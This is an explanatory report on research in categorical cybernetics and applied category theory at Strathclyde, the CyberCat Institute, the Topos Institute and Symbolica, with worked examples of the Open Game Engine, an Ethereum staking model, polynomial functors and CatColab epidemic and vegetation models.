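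| Eigil Rischel | *Markov Fibrations* | Radu Mardare and Neil Ghani | November 2025 |

Gavranović went on to work at Symbolica. The group's pages list no later employer for Rodríguez Sakamoto or Rischel. Rodríguez Sakamoto's thesis, *Categorical models in control theory & reinforcement learning* (2026), looks for connections between methods in the two fields that pass information in both directions. It builds on his work with Hedges describing value iteration with optics.

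Capucci's studentship ran from 2020 to 2024. He wrote on his personal site that he was submitting his thesis while working as an independent researcher in the Safeguarded AI programme. In December 2025 the group still listed him as a doctoral student, along with Braithwaite, whose studentship was due to end in October 2026.

### The group today

Categorical cybernetics is now a much smaller part of the group's work. By December 2025 the group listed Hedges and Ghani as alumni. Its academic staff were McBride, Clemens Kupke, Bob Atkey, Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg, Guillaume Allais, Ross Horne, Jan de Muijnck-Hughes and Vikraman Choudhury. Most work on types, logic or program verification, and Atkey also works on safe and verified AI. Axel Ljungström joined as a lecturer in September 2026, according to the news on the Mathematically Structured Programming Group's *Recent MSP publications* page.

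The University of Strathclyde's older, undated page *Mathematically structured programming* had a separate paragraph on Hedges's open games. In November 2026, the Mathematically Structured Programming Group listed its research themes as functional programming and type theory, logic, and category theory, and its home page didn't mention games or cybernetics.

Some connections remain. Ghani wrote a paper with Nordvall Forsberg and the doctoral student Samuel Fish in July 2026. After becoming an alumnus, Hedges was still listed as the supervisor of Braithwaite and of Fiona Blackett, who began her doctorate in January 2025.

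### Grants and studentships

Public money has paid for much of the Mathematically Structured Programming Group's research, but none of the projects on the group's *Grants* page has "games" or "cybernetics" in its title. The work on categorical cybernetics depended largely on funding for individuals. When they wrote the foundations paper, Gavranović and Capucci had doctoral studentships and Hedges held a Chancellor's Fellowship, an academic post at the university.

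| Project or studentship | Funder | Dates | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Systems | National Physical Laboratory (NPL) | 2019–2024 | – |
| Gavranović's doctorate | Doctoral Training Partnership | 2019–2024 | – |
| Capucci's doctorate | EPSRC | 2020–2024 | – |
| Coalgebraic Foundations for Quantitative Verification | Leverhulme Trust | 2021–2025 | – |
| Braithwaite's doctorate | EPSRC, with a contribution from NPL | 2021–2026 | – |
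| A Correct-by-Construction Approach to Approximate Computation | EPSRC | 2023–2027 | £865,000 |
| Doctorate on compositional free energy | Verses, an AI company | 2024–2027 | – |
| Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | ARIA, through Safeguarded AI | From 2024 | £750,000 |

The two amounts come from Heriot-Watt University's page *A Correct-by-Construction Approach to Approximate Computation*, which covers both projects. They are budgets for whole collaborations, so Strathclyde's share is smaller. The Strathclyde group gives August 2025 as the end date of the ARIA project, while Heriot-Watt gives 2027.

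Among the large grants, the approximate-computation project has the closest link to categorical cybernetics. It mainly aims to develop a programming language that tracks how far a calculated value may be from the true one. The researchers also planned to develop an approximate game theory, because their case studies in biology and digital twins (computer models of particular physical systems) involve agents that must decide under uncertainty.

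Companies have mostly supported the group's work outside categorical cybernetics. Microsoft Research funded two doctoral scholarships on programming languages, and the group ran knowledge-transfer partnerships with Symphonic Software from 2017 to 2019 and Cambridge Quantum Computing from 2019 to 2021. The Verses studentship, with Hedges as principal investigator, is the clearest case of a company paying for categorical cybernetics research at Strathclyde.

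## What does the CyberCat Institute do, and how does it support itself?

The CyberCat Institute does research in categorical cybernetics and tries to turn the results into companies. It began in 2022 as an informal network of researchers, several of them from Strathclyde. In 2023 the network set up a company, 20squares, around its game theory software, the Open Game Engine. The company then provided seed money for a nonprofit, which the founders incorporated in 2024 as the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics.

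This history comes from a profile that the CyberCat Institute published in March 2025. The profile describes 20squares as independent and profitable, but doesn't give the company's revenue or how much it contributes. An earlier part of the history has outside confirmation, because the Ethereum Foundation's *ESP Grantee Roundup* (2021) includes the engine, which the economist Philipp Zahn was developing with Jules Hedges. The foundation supports work on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers).

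*The Build Your Own Open Games Engine Bootcamp* (2024), a CyberCat Institute programming tutorial from the 20squares blog, also links the company to the institute. It mentions that "we spawned an entire research institute" to develop the mathematics behind the engine. The tutorial comes from the same circle of people it describes, so it adds little independent support.

The engine is open source and free to use, so 20squares presumably earns its money by building and analysing models for clients.

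### From research to spin-offs

The founders want the institute to support ideas from basic research until they become separate companies. It coordinates its members' projects, seeks funding for them and holds events, such as a workshop in Edinburgh on mathematics for governance design, where about half the participants were social scientists and half were category theorists. It also incubates technologies for commercial use. In 2025 these included several kinds of machine learning and tools for mechanism design, which is the design of rules, such as those of an auction, for participants with their own interests. The founders planned to spin off at least one or two technologies a year.

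Researchers who want to commercialise an invention usually go through their university's technology transfer office. The institute's founders wanted to avoid the "common pitfalls" of that route, which they don't specify, and to keep administration light. They believe informal contact between researchers, practitioners and company founders is the best way to find promising technologies. They also regard a for-profit company as the best test of whether abstract mathematics is economically useful.

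Spin-offs take precedence over the institute by design. The nonprofit exists mainly to do what an informal network can't, such as apply for research grants or sign contracts for applied research. In March 2025 the founders still described a fully staffed organisation as a plan for the near future.

They reported that two more technologies had begun to turn into companies in 2024. One, a pricing engine, had "an international airline" as a client. The other, a new approach to quantum cryptography, had received "significant venture funding". The institute names neither the airline nor the cryptography company, so both claims are hard to check.

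The CyberCat Institute's later posts describe the airline work more modestly. *The Untapped Potential of Game Theory in Revenue Management* (May 2025) calls it a six-month research pilot that had recently ended. The two descriptions are compatible, since a client can pay for a pilot, but a pilot is weaker evidence of demand than a continuing contract would be.

### Two sellers in the Open Game Engine

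The Open Game Engine is a small language for describing games, built inside the programming language Haskell. A modeller writes each decision or calculation as a separate block, then joins them. The software treats each block as an open game, with moves passing forward and payoffs passing back.

For example, suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them £4. Each shop chooses a high price of £10 or a low price of £8 without knowing the other's choice. A hundred customers each buy one item from the cheaper shop, or split equally if the prices are the same. If both prices are high, each shop sells 50 items at a profit of £6 each and earns £300. If both are low, each earns 50 × £4 = £200. A shop that undercuts the other sells all 100 items and earns £400, while the other earns nothing.

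| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | A £300, B £300 | A £0, B £400 |
| **A charges the low price** | A £400, B £0 | A £200, B £200 |

This game has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Karachalias and van der Silk (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Open Games*, wrote the Prisoner's Dilemma in the engine's language as two joined blocks, one for each player. In the pricing game, the main lines of A's block would be:

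```
operation : dependentDecision "shopA" (const [High, Low]) ;
outputs   : priceA ;
returns   : profit priceA priceB ;
```

The "operation" line lists A's options, "outputs" names the chosen price, and "returns" gives the profit A receives. That profit depends on priceB, which comes from B's block. B's block has the same form with the names swapped.

The modeller then proposes a strategy for each shop, and the engine checks whether the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Symbolic Open Games*, an undated working note on improving the software, describes the procedure. For each player, the engine keeps everyone else's strategy fixed and compares the payoff from the proposed strategy with the payoff from every move available to that player. If no player can do better with another move, the strategies are an equilibrium.

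If the modeller proposes high prices for both shops, the check runs as follows:

1. Keep B's price high. A earns £300 with the high price and £400 with the low price, so A would switch.
2. Keep A's price high. B has the same two choices and would also switch.
3. At least one shop would switch, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

The modeller can repeat the check for the other pairs:

| Prices (A, B) | A's profit now | A's profit after switching | B's profit now | B's profit after switching | Equilibrium? |
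|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | £300 | £400 | £300 | £400 | No |
| High, low | £0 | £200 | £400 | £300 | No |
| Low, high | £400 | £300 | £0 | £200 | No |
| Low, low | £200 | £0 | £200 | £0 | Yes |

In the mathematical theory, the check returns only true or false. According to the CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), the engine also records, for each decision, the move and its payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and couldn't see. When both prices are high, for example, A's record includes the low price as the best move and £400 as its payoff.

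This extra information is useful when a modeller runs the check many times with different numbers. Suppose the low price is £6 instead of £8. A shop that undercuts its competitor now earns £200, less than the £300 it would earn by keeping its price high. High prices for both shops become an equilibrium. Low prices for both remain one too, since each shop earns £100 and would earn nothing by raising its price alone. The engine can confirm both equilibria but doesn't predict which one the shops will reach.

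The engine tests proposed strategies by trying the possible moves one by one. This works for a choice between two prices, but not for every decision. A move in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can include any 256-bit number, of which there are about 10⁷⁷. *Symbolic Open Games* suggests using an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetical conditions. The solver would search for any move that gives a player a higher payoff than the proposed one. If it proved that no such move existed for any player, the strategies would be an equilibrium.

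### What composition saves

A payoff table grows quickly, reaching 1,024 entries for ten shops that each choose between two prices. In the engine, the modeller adds a block for each new shop and extends the rule that calculates profits.

Changing what a player knows is also easy. To let B see A's price before choosing, the modeller adds priceA to the inputs of B's block and leaves A's block alone. B's strategy then becomes a rule for responding to each price, such as "charge whatever A charges". With the original prices, the engine would reject that rule if A's price is high, because B would earn £300 by matching A and £400 by undercutting.

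Joining games is harder than joining ordinary pieces of software, because the best choice in a game may change when another player arrives. *Compositional game theory* (2016), the first version of the paper that Hedges and Neil Ghani published with two others in 2018, acknowledges that such emergent effects make a compositional theory surprising. The theory deals with them by judging each choice relative to its context. A part of a game therefore has no fixed list of equilibria that a modeller could reuse everywhere.

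The engine's makers don't claim that it can represent games that couldn't be represented before. *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021), which Hedges and Zahn wrote with others, calls compositional game theory "a representational advance" and says that it doesn't overcome any formal limitation of classical game theory. The 20squares tutorial compares the gain to that of writing a program in a modern language instead of assembly code, the low-level instructions of a particular processor. An economist could build the same model without the engine, but the engine should make it quicker to write and revise. The checker still has to try the moves, so shorter code doesn't make the calculation faster.

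### A model of Ethereum staking

The CyberCat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling* (2022) applies the engine to a simplified version of Ethereum's staking protocol. Participants deposit money and earn rewards for helping to maintain the blockchain. In each round of the model, a proposer either adds a block to the chain or waits. Two validators then vote for the block they consider the newest legitimate one on the chain. The proposer and validators receive their rewards in the next round, and only if their block or vote is on the chain with the most support.

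The modellers wrote separate blocks for the proposer's decision, a validator's decision, the vote count and the payments, then joined them into a model of one round. They also had to supply the chain at the start of the round and a rule for the payments in the next round. Because each block has a fixed interface, a user can change how much a validator earns by editing only one place.

They first tested honest behaviour, in which the proposer builds on the newest block and the validators vote for the result. Using the engine, they found that no participant could gain by doing something else, so the protocol worked as its designers intended.

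Next they modelled an attack. The proposer from the previous round holds back a block and releases it after the new, honest proposer has added one. The chain now has two possible newest blocks, neither with any votes. To describe this, the modellers added one input for the delayed block and one step to merge it into the chain, and reused the rest of the model. The engine gave these results:

| How the validators vote | Equilibrium? |
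|---|---|
| Both for the honest proposer's block | Yes |
| Both for the attacker's block | Yes |
| Each picks one of the two at random | No |

Validators earn a reward only if their vote ends up on the winning chain, so each wants to vote the same way as the other. If one votes for the attacker's block, the other has no reason to vote for the honest block. Random voting fails because the two votes may contradict each other. As with the shops and their £6 price, there are two equilibria, and the payoffs don't guarantee the one the designers wanted.

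The engine reproduced a weakness that other researchers had already described in an earlier version of the protocol. The modellers also had to insert the delay by hand. Open games at the time recorded the order of moves but not their timing, so it was difficult to represent a player who waits for the right moment. The model therefore shows what the validators might do after a delay, but not whether a proposer would choose to cause one. The institute put this problem at the top of its list for further work. It also warned that the engine makes it easier to try several models but can't guarantee that any of them will be useful.

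In another published use of the engine, *Using the Open Game engine to model MEV*, Jansma studied how an Ethereum block proposer could profit by reordering other people's transactions or adding its own, work done during an Ethereum fellowship. *A compositional game to fairly divide homogeneous cake* (2023) examines the rule that one person cuts a cake and another chooses a piece. Chaining that rule together for more people gives exponentially unfair shares, and the paper also uses the engine to analyse an alternative.

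### From checking strategies to learning them

The pricing engine reuses the same software to search for good strategies, rather than to check whether given strategies are an equilibrium. The institute's programmers replace the engine's check on each decision with the payoff itself, and connect that payoff to an optimiser, which repeatedly adjusts the strategy to raise the payoff. The backward pass through the joined blocks already carries the value of later events to earlier decisions, so this part of the engine needs little change.

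Karachalias and van der Silk, who worked at the software company Tweag, had tried something similar in 2022. They connected the engine to RLlib, a reinforcement learning library, and trained players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player learned to defect against an opponent that always defected. Cooperating was the best reply to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Two players learning at the same time defected when training episodes were short and cooperated when each episode lasted 100 rounds.

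For the two shops, cooperation would mean that both learn to keep their prices high at the customers' expense. The CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine* page lists a project, based on the engine, that studies whether pricing algorithms might collude under realistic training conditions.

In the airline pilot, a strategy was a policy for changing a ticket's price over time. Each flight has its own pricing problem, but connecting flights link these problems, and the same airlines compete on many routes. The researchers expected their method to do better than traditional models because it can follow this structure.

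They describe two ways to use the model. One is to fix the competitor's policy and learn the best response, with strong mathematical guarantees that the learning will settle down. The other is to let both airlines learn at once, which has few guarantees, though the researchers found that it usually worked well in practice.

Neither of the institute's two posts on the pilot gives a revenue figure or compares the approach with the airline's existing method. The May post advertises it as a way to avoid "markets from spiraling down", meaning a price war. So the same tools could help a regulator look for collusion or help a company keep its prices up.

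### Mission, management and accounts

The CyberCat Institute's website still has an older description of it as something between a university and a start-up, focused mainly on machine learning and economic theory. By January 2026 the home page had the slogan "Governance and control for the age of AI". The institute now aims to use mathematics and software to help people govern systems that can learn and make decisions, and wants the results to benefit humanity as well as the systems' users.

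The description has changed from naming academic subjects to naming a problem that the institute wants to solve. Its work seems to have changed less. Of the 15 latest posts on the home page in January 2026, only the one about the Edinburgh workshop was evidently about governance. Seven were about programming topics such as user interfaces and checking data types. The institute's interest in AI also predates 2026, since it had published three posts on AI safety by spring 2024.

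The blog published at least six posts in 2025. Besides the profile and the two posts on pricing, they covered programming with dependent types, diagrams for deep learning and the long-delayed work on dependent optics. None announced another spin-off after the two reported in March. Between January and August 2026 the blog seems to have gained only one post, judging by how far the older entries had moved down the CyberCat Institute site. Research seems to have continued, since Hedges and two colleagues had work at the 2026 Applied Category Theory conference.

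It is unclear who runs the institute. Hedges and Zahn are most closely associated with the engine, but the 2025 profile and the institute's other descriptions of itself list no director or board and include no financial accounts. The institute gives its location only as the European Union, where nonprofits register in individual countries, so outsiders don't know which register to search. Its known sources of support are seed money from 20squares, the Ethereum Foundation's grant for the engine, and applied research such as the airline pilot. The institute has not published how much it received from each, or whether the airline paid for the pilot.

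## What does the Topos Institute do, and how much of it concerns feedback and control?

The Topos Institute is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, with a subsidiary in Oxford. Its staff develop mathematics and software for modelling complex systems. Unlike the CyberCat Institute, it names its leaders and publishes audited accounts. Only a small part of its work deals directly with feedback and control. Much more of it concerns a general theory of how systems fit together, which applies to controllers, epidemics, ecosystems and databases.

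### People and purpose

The Topos Institute dates from 2019 and its subsidiary, Topos Research UK, from 2024, according to *Postdoctoral Researcher*, the institute's 2025 advertisement for a post in Oxford. The institute began operating in Berkeley in early 2021.

Brendan Fong is chief executive and a trustee of the UK organisation. He has a doctorate in computer science from Oxford and is a founding executive editor of *Compositionality*, the journal linked to the ACT conferences, according to the Topos Institute's *Brendan Fong* page. David Spivak, who wrote the textbook *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory* with Fong, joined Topos after a decade at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He leads a research group on collective intelligence and is treasurer of the US organisation, according to the Topos Institute's *David Spivak* page. The Institute announced in *Welcoming our new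 Director of Research, Shaowei Lin* (2023) that Spivak became Senior Scientist in 2023, when Lin took over as Director of Research.

The staff come from several disciplines. Evan Patterson, the Principal Research Scientist, has a doctorate in statistics and builds tools for scientific modelling. Tim Hosgood, the Social Impact Lead, did his earlier research in geometry. Mitchell Riley is a type theorist working on the theory behind the institute's modelling and database software. The institute spent $1.49 million on salaries in the year to September 2025, 23% more than the year before, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

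The Topos Institute's stated goal is "a world where the systems that surround us benefit us all". Its *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2026), an advertisement for a post in Berkeley, mentions climate change, pandemics, agriculture and education as problems on which better models could help people cooperate. This aim is much broader than the CyberCat Institute's interest in governing systems that learn and make decisions.

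Topos wants mathematicians and programmers to work closely together, so that new theory leads to usable software and problems with the software lead to new theory. Patterson described this approach in its *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) and wrote that a mix of research grants, industrial contracts and philanthropy makes it possible. FreakTakes' *A Category Theory-Inspired BBN* compares Topos to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the American engineering firm that helped build the forerunner of the internet. BBN also combined grants with contracts and organised its teams more flexibly than a university.

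In late November 2026, the Topos Institute's *Jobs* page advertised these posts, along with summer positions in both cities:

- a postdoctoral researcher in Berkeley, to work on the theory of systems and on how to specify and verify a system part by part
- a software engineer in Berkeley, to design and implement type theories
- a software engineer in Oxford, to develop software for particular practical problems

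### How close the work comes to categorical cybernetics

The table lists the main subjects on which Topos researchers have published, sorted by closeness to categorical cybernetics. It is based on the Topos Institute's *Output*, a list of papers, talks and software up to early 2025, and on later work.

| Line of work | Examples | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and control | A 2024 paper on model predictive control, and a 2022 paper on deep learning and prediction markets | Same subject |
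| Polynomial functors | Spivak and Nelson Niu's book on interacting systems | Same kind of two-way map |
| Double-categorical systems theory | Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers's general framework | Covers feedback loops, but without a separate role for the controller |
| Modelling software | CatColab and the AlgebraicJulia programming libraries | Models often contain feedback, but users mostly describe and simulate them |
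| Logic, language and mathematical knowledge | Type theory, and software that extracts concepts from mathematical texts | Little connection |

The control paper describes a method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, takes only the first step and then plans again. The publication list also includes *Compositional Active Inference I*, Toby St Clere Smithe's work on systems that perceive and act. But such papers are a small minority of the list, which has far more on logic, databases and extracting concepts from text.

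Control and learning seem to have become less prominent at the Topos Institute, judging by its blog. Between 2021 and 2024, the blog had posts on deep neural networks, strategic games, AI planning and Bayesian updating. None of the 41 posts published between January 2025 and 9 November 2026 mentions feedback, control or games in its title. Two of them are about using large language models to help people write formal models, but not about how language models learn. Four concern dynamical or open systems in general, and five are about CatColab. Titles are a crude guide, since a post on systems in general may be useful to a control engineer.

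### Machines as polynomials

Many real machines accept different inputs at different times, which ordinary lenses can't express. In *Polynomial Functors* (2023), Niu and Spivak describe such machines with polynomials like those in school algebra. Each term stands for one possible output, and its exponent is the number of inputs the machine accepts while showing that output.

Take a drinks machine with three possible displays:

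- "Insert coin" permits one input, a coin.
- "Choose a drink" permits three inputs: tea, coffee and refund.
- "Empty" permits no input.

Its polynomial is

p = y¹ + y³ + y⁰ = y + y³ + 1

The letter y marks a place for whatever happens next. Anyone who knows p knows how to use the machine, but p doesn't contain the machine's internal states. Suppose the machine starts with two cups. It then has five states:

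| State | Display | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Two cups, unpaid | Insert coin | Coin: two cups, paid |
| Two cups, paid | Choose a drink | Tea or coffee: one cup, unpaid. Refund: two cups, unpaid |
| One cup, unpaid | Insert coin | Coin: one cup, paid |
| One cup, paid | Choose a drink | Tea or coffee: no cups. Refund: one cup, unpaid |
| No cups | Empty | None |

A polynomial functor is this expression with sets in place of numbers. For a set X, p(X) contains every way to choose a display and then assign a member of X to each button that the display permits. If X is the set of five states, p(X) has 5 + 5³ + 1 = 131 members. Each member specifies a state's display and which state each permitted button leads to. A designer of a five-state machine with these displays therefore picks one of the 131 members for each state.

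A map from one polynomial to another has a forward part, which turns each output of the first into an output of the second. It also has a backward part, which turns each input allowed with that output of the second into an input for the first. Such a map is a dependent lens, the kind of lens that the Strathclyde team wanted to combine with optics.

The drinks machine is itself such a map. If S is its set of states, the machine is a map

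S·y^S → p

which here means 5y⁵ → y + y³ + 1. The forward part assigns a display to each state. The backward part takes the current state and a permitted input, and gives the next state. One definition therefore covers both the machine and the connections between machines.

### A thermostat in the same language

To see how machines interact, suppose a room is either cold or warm and accepts a heater setting, on or off. Its polynomial is 2y², because it has two outputs and each permits two inputs. A simple thermostat outputs a heater setting and accepts a temperature, so its polynomial is also 2y².

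Side by side, the two machines have 2 × 2 = 4 combined outputs and 2 × 2 = 4 combined inputs, so their joint polynomial is 4y⁴. An engineer connects them with a map from 4y⁴ to y, the polynomial for a closed system, which sends no information out and accepts only a signal to take the next step. At each step, the backward part of the map passes the room's temperature to the thermostat and the thermostat's setting to the room.

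Suppose the room becomes warm one step after the heater is on and cold one step after it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on one step after it receives "cold" and off one step after it receives "warm".

| Step | Room | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cold | Off |
| 1 | Cold | On |
| 2 | Warm | On |
| 3 | Warm | Off |
| 4 | Cold | Off |

After four steps the system returns to its starting state. Either machine alone would settle into one state if its input were constant, so the cycle comes from the connection between them and the delay in their responses.

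The wiring can also change as the system runs, because the backward part may choose inputs differently for different outputs. For example, the thermostat could disconnect when a sensor detects an open window. Spivak's work on dynamic operads goes further by letting the connections adapt to what passes through them, as they do in deep learning.

Polynomials describe what a controller can observe and do, but not its goal. In the thermostat example, the rule was fixed in advance. Unlike a bare polynomial, the framework in the Strathclyde foundations paper has a place for an optimiser or player who chooses the rule.

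### Wiring systems together and comparing them

Engineers also need to compare systems, for example to check whether a simple model fairly summarizes a detailed one or whether a system ever settles down. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers give one framework for both wiring systems together and comparing them.

Older frameworks handled only part of this. Some described wiring patterns explicitly but had no maps between systems, or only maps between systems with identical interfaces. Another allowed maps between systems with different interfaces, but assumed that every interface divides into inputs and outputs. That division is artificial for many physical connections, such as two joined pipes, where water can flow either way.

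Libkind and Myers use a double category, which has two kinds of arrow. In their diagrams, horizontal arrows represent ways to wire systems together, and vertical arrows represent comparisons between systems. Squares connect the two kinds of arrow and show when comparisons between parts combine into a comparison between the assembled systems.

One of their examples is an epidemic. They start with two small models, each with its own interface:

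- Infection: a susceptible person meets an infected person, and both are then infected.
- Recovery: an infected person becomes a recovered person.

Joining the models at the infected population gives SIR, a standard model named after its susceptible, infected and recovered groups. A comparison can merge the recovered group with the susceptible group, which gives a model of a disease people can catch again. Another comparison embeds SIR in a larger model in which some patients die.

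A system's behaviour over time is also a comparison between systems. Libkind and Myers describe a clock as a simple machine that moves from one moment to the next. A map from the clock to another system assigns a state to every moment, following that system's rules, and so describes a possible history of the system. For the thermostat, a clock with four positions is enough, since the cycle repeats after four steps. A steady state would be a map from a clock with one position. The thermostat has no steady state because each of its four states leads to another state.

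The histories of the parts also fit together:

| | Receives | Shows |
|---|---|---|
| Room | Off, on, on, off | Cold, cold, warm, warm |
| Thermostat | Cold, cold, warm, warm | Off, on, on, off |

The room and the thermostat each receive the other's output, so their two histories combine into a history of the whole system, which is the cycle in the earlier table.

A system's parts don't always fully determine its behaviour. In such cases, Libkind and Myers write, a researcher can often derive some of that behaviour and then study what is missing.

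Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable, are maps between systems too. As of 2025, Libkind and Myers planned to attach a Lyapunov function to each part of a system and combine the functions along with the parts. An engineer could then show that a large system is stable without analysing it all at once. Myers and Capucci presented related results at the 2026 ACT conference. ARIA, a British government research agency, funded the 2025 paper.

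In this framework a controller is another system like any other. Distinguishing it from the system it controls requires further structure, which Capucci and Myers had already proposed in their 2023 paper on triple categories.

### CatColab

CatColab is a web application in which several people can build a formal model together. Topos had earlier put much of its mathematics into AlgebraicJulia, a set of libraries for the Julia programming language, but AlgebraicJulia's developers concluded that most scientists would never learn enough category theory to use them. Kevin Carlson wrote in the Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) that they had decided to build "the first approachable, useful, flexible killer app of category theory" themselves.

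A CatColab user first chooses a kind of model, which CatColab calls a logic, and then adds the model's elements one at a time in a notebook. The software allows only connections that make sense in the chosen logic. An analysis panel can draw the model or, for some logics, simulate it.

| Logic | What it describes | Available by |
|---|---|---|
| Olog | Kinds of things and the relationships between them | October 2024 |
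| Database schema | Tables and their columns | October 2024 |
| Regulatory network | Molecules that promote or inhibit one another | October 2024 |
| Causal loop diagram | Quantities that raise or lower one another | October 2024 |
| Stock-and-flow diagram | Amounts, and the rates at which they move between groups | October 2024 |
| Petri net | Processes that use up some things and produce others | January 2026 |
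| Polynomial differential equations | Quantities that change continuously over time | June 2026 |

Each logic has a mathematical definition, which the developers call a double theory. Regulatory networks and causal loop diagrams have the same definition, so the developers wrote the underlying code once and changed only the presentation. Carlson wrote that CatColab was "actually unimaginable" before Patterson and Michael Lambert's papers on double theories.

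The institute's most direct connection with cybernetics is a tool that finds feedback loops. In a causal loop diagram, a positive link means two quantities move in the same direction, and a negative link means they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs around a loop gives its overall sign. A negative loop counteracts changes, and a positive loop reinforces them. For example, more rabbits lead to more foxes (+), and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits (−), so the loop is negative.

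Category theory helps with the search because a chain of links composes into a single link whose sign is the product of the signs in the chain. The software can therefore find reinforcing loops of any length by looking for one small pattern.

### The 2025 and 2026 releases

The main advance since version 0.2 came out in February 2025 has been composition. The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) illustrates this with foxes, rabbits and grass. The user builds a general predator and prey model once, then adds two copies to a larger model, one with foxes as predator and rabbits as prey, the other with rabbits as predator and grass as prey. The copies share the rabbit, and an improvement to the general model can be used in both.

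At first, users could compose models only in CatColab's simpler logics. Version 0.5 extended this to Petri nets in March 2026. By June, users could compose models in every logic, according to the Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026).

With Petri nets, a user can now build the SIR epidemic from its two parts. The software turns the result into equations using the law of mass action, which makes the rate of a process proportional to the product of the quantities that go into it. Writing b for the infection rate and c for the recovery rate, the equations are:

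- change in S = −bSI
- change in I = bSI − cI
- change in R = cI

Suppose there are 90 susceptible people and 10 infected people, with b = 0.002 and c = 0.1 per day. Infection moves 0.002 × 90 × 10 = 1.8 people a day from S to I, and recovery moves 0.1 × 10 = 1 person a day from I to R. The infected group therefore grows by 0.8 people a day.

To include vaccination, the user adds a third part that moves 5% of susceptible people to the recovered group each day, which is 4.5 people at the start. The rates of the three parts add up:

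| Part | Change in S | Change in I | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | −1.8 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Recovery | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Vaccination | −4.5 | 0 | +4.5 |
| Total | −6.3 | +0.8 | +5.5 |

Nobody has to rewrite the infection or recovery model. An epidemiologist could write the same equations by hand, so the benefit is that a large model stays easy to change.

CatColab can also simulate Petri nets with random events, which matters when only a few people are infected and chance may end an outbreak. Another analysis checks whether a system can reach a given state. Version 0.6 added a diagram of how a model's parts fit together, a history of edits and a connection to Julia. At release, the developers used that connection only for a small demonstration.

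### A model of plants and water

The following month, Matt Cuffaro of Topos described a more ambitious use of the Julia connection. Cuffaro (2026), in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, applied it to the Klausmeier model, which describes how vegetation and water interact on a hillside. If w is the amount of water and n is the amount of vegetation, the model has two equations:

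- change in w = rainfall − w − wn² + water flowing downhill
- change in n = wn² − mn + plants spreading

Here m is the rate at which plants die. The term wn² is the water that plants take up, so it appears as a loss in the water equation and a gain in the plant equation. The two equations form a feedback loop, since more water helps plants grow and more plants leave less water.

Cuffaro wrote the two equations as separate models and joined them by their shared quantities, w and n. A scientist could therefore replace the plant model and keep the water model. CatColab sends the combined model to Decapodes, a Julia program that simulates quantities spread over space.

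The work also needed new mathematics. In 2024, Topos researchers had tried to connect the programs with a model of fluid flow, but CatColab couldn't yet join the parts of such a model or describe operations with more than one input, such as multiplying two quantities. To solve the second problem, they extended the theory of logics to include operations that take a list of inputs.

The work produced a working connection between the programs but no new finding about vegetation. Cuffaro didn't compare how long it took with how long it would take to write the simulation directly in Julia. CatColab also lacked an important check. It stored the equations but didn't verify that each operation received the right kind of quantity, because the researchers didn't yet fully understand the mathematics this required. In July 2026, a user could therefore still combine operations that didn't fit together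 without CatColab catching the mistake.

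## What happened when venture capital backed category theory at Symbolica?

George Morgan, a former engineer on Tesla's self-driving system, founded the AI company Symbolica in 2022. The company raised $31 million in 2024, partly for a plan to design neural networks with category theory. By 2026, the three researchers who led the work behind the funding had left, and Symbolica's main product was Agentica, software for building agents that run on other companies' language models.

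### From hypergraphs to category theory

Morgan left Tesla because he doubted that ever larger models and more data would be enough. He wanted models that could reason according to rules. Goldman (2024) reported in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit* that Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, gave Morgan $2 million to show that category theory could bring reasoning to AI. Khosla, who recalled that Morgan did so "very credibly", then invested much more.

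Two of Symbolica's research leads, Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard, corrected this story in a comment under Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024). They wrote that the seed money was for symbolic reasoning, and that the original plan was to make learning more efficient by hypergraph rewriting. A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join any number of points, and a rewriting rule replaces one small pattern in it with another. The plan proved unworkable, but they don't explain why.

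The company turned to categorical deep learning about five months before the comment, so around November 2023. Gavranović had just finished his doctoral thesis on the subject, and he and Lessard began a research plan and a position paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind. A separate engineering team at the company built a model that, unlike GPT-style models, processed text without predicting it one piece at a time. Gavranović and Lessard say both developments persuaded the investors. The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) credits the position paper more, describing the round as "based largely on applications of the ideas" in it.

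Gavranović and Lessard were recruiting for the company when they wrote, so they had a reason to make it look good. But they knew the events first-hand, and recruiters would be unlikely to invent a failed first plan.

Khosla Ventures led the round, which closed in April 2024 or shortly before. Day One Ventures, General Catalyst, Abstract Ventures and Buckley Ventures also invested. Goldman gives the amount as $33 million, the sum of the $31 million and the earlier $2 million. Symbolica then had 16 staff and didn't disclose its valuation. Its advisers included Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, according to VentureBeat's *Move over deep learning*.

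### A network that respects a symmetry

Some researchers describe a neural network by the conditions it should satisfy, while others describe it by the operations it performs. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) proposes one mathematical theory for both, to close the gap between them. The position paper first appeared as *Categorical Deep Learning: An Algebraic Theory of Architectures*, and later under a longer title in the proceedings of a 2024 machine-learning conference.

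Its starting point is geometric deep learning, which derives the design of a network from the symmetries of its data. Take an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a layer that computes two outputs:

- y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂
- y₂ = cx₁ + dx₂

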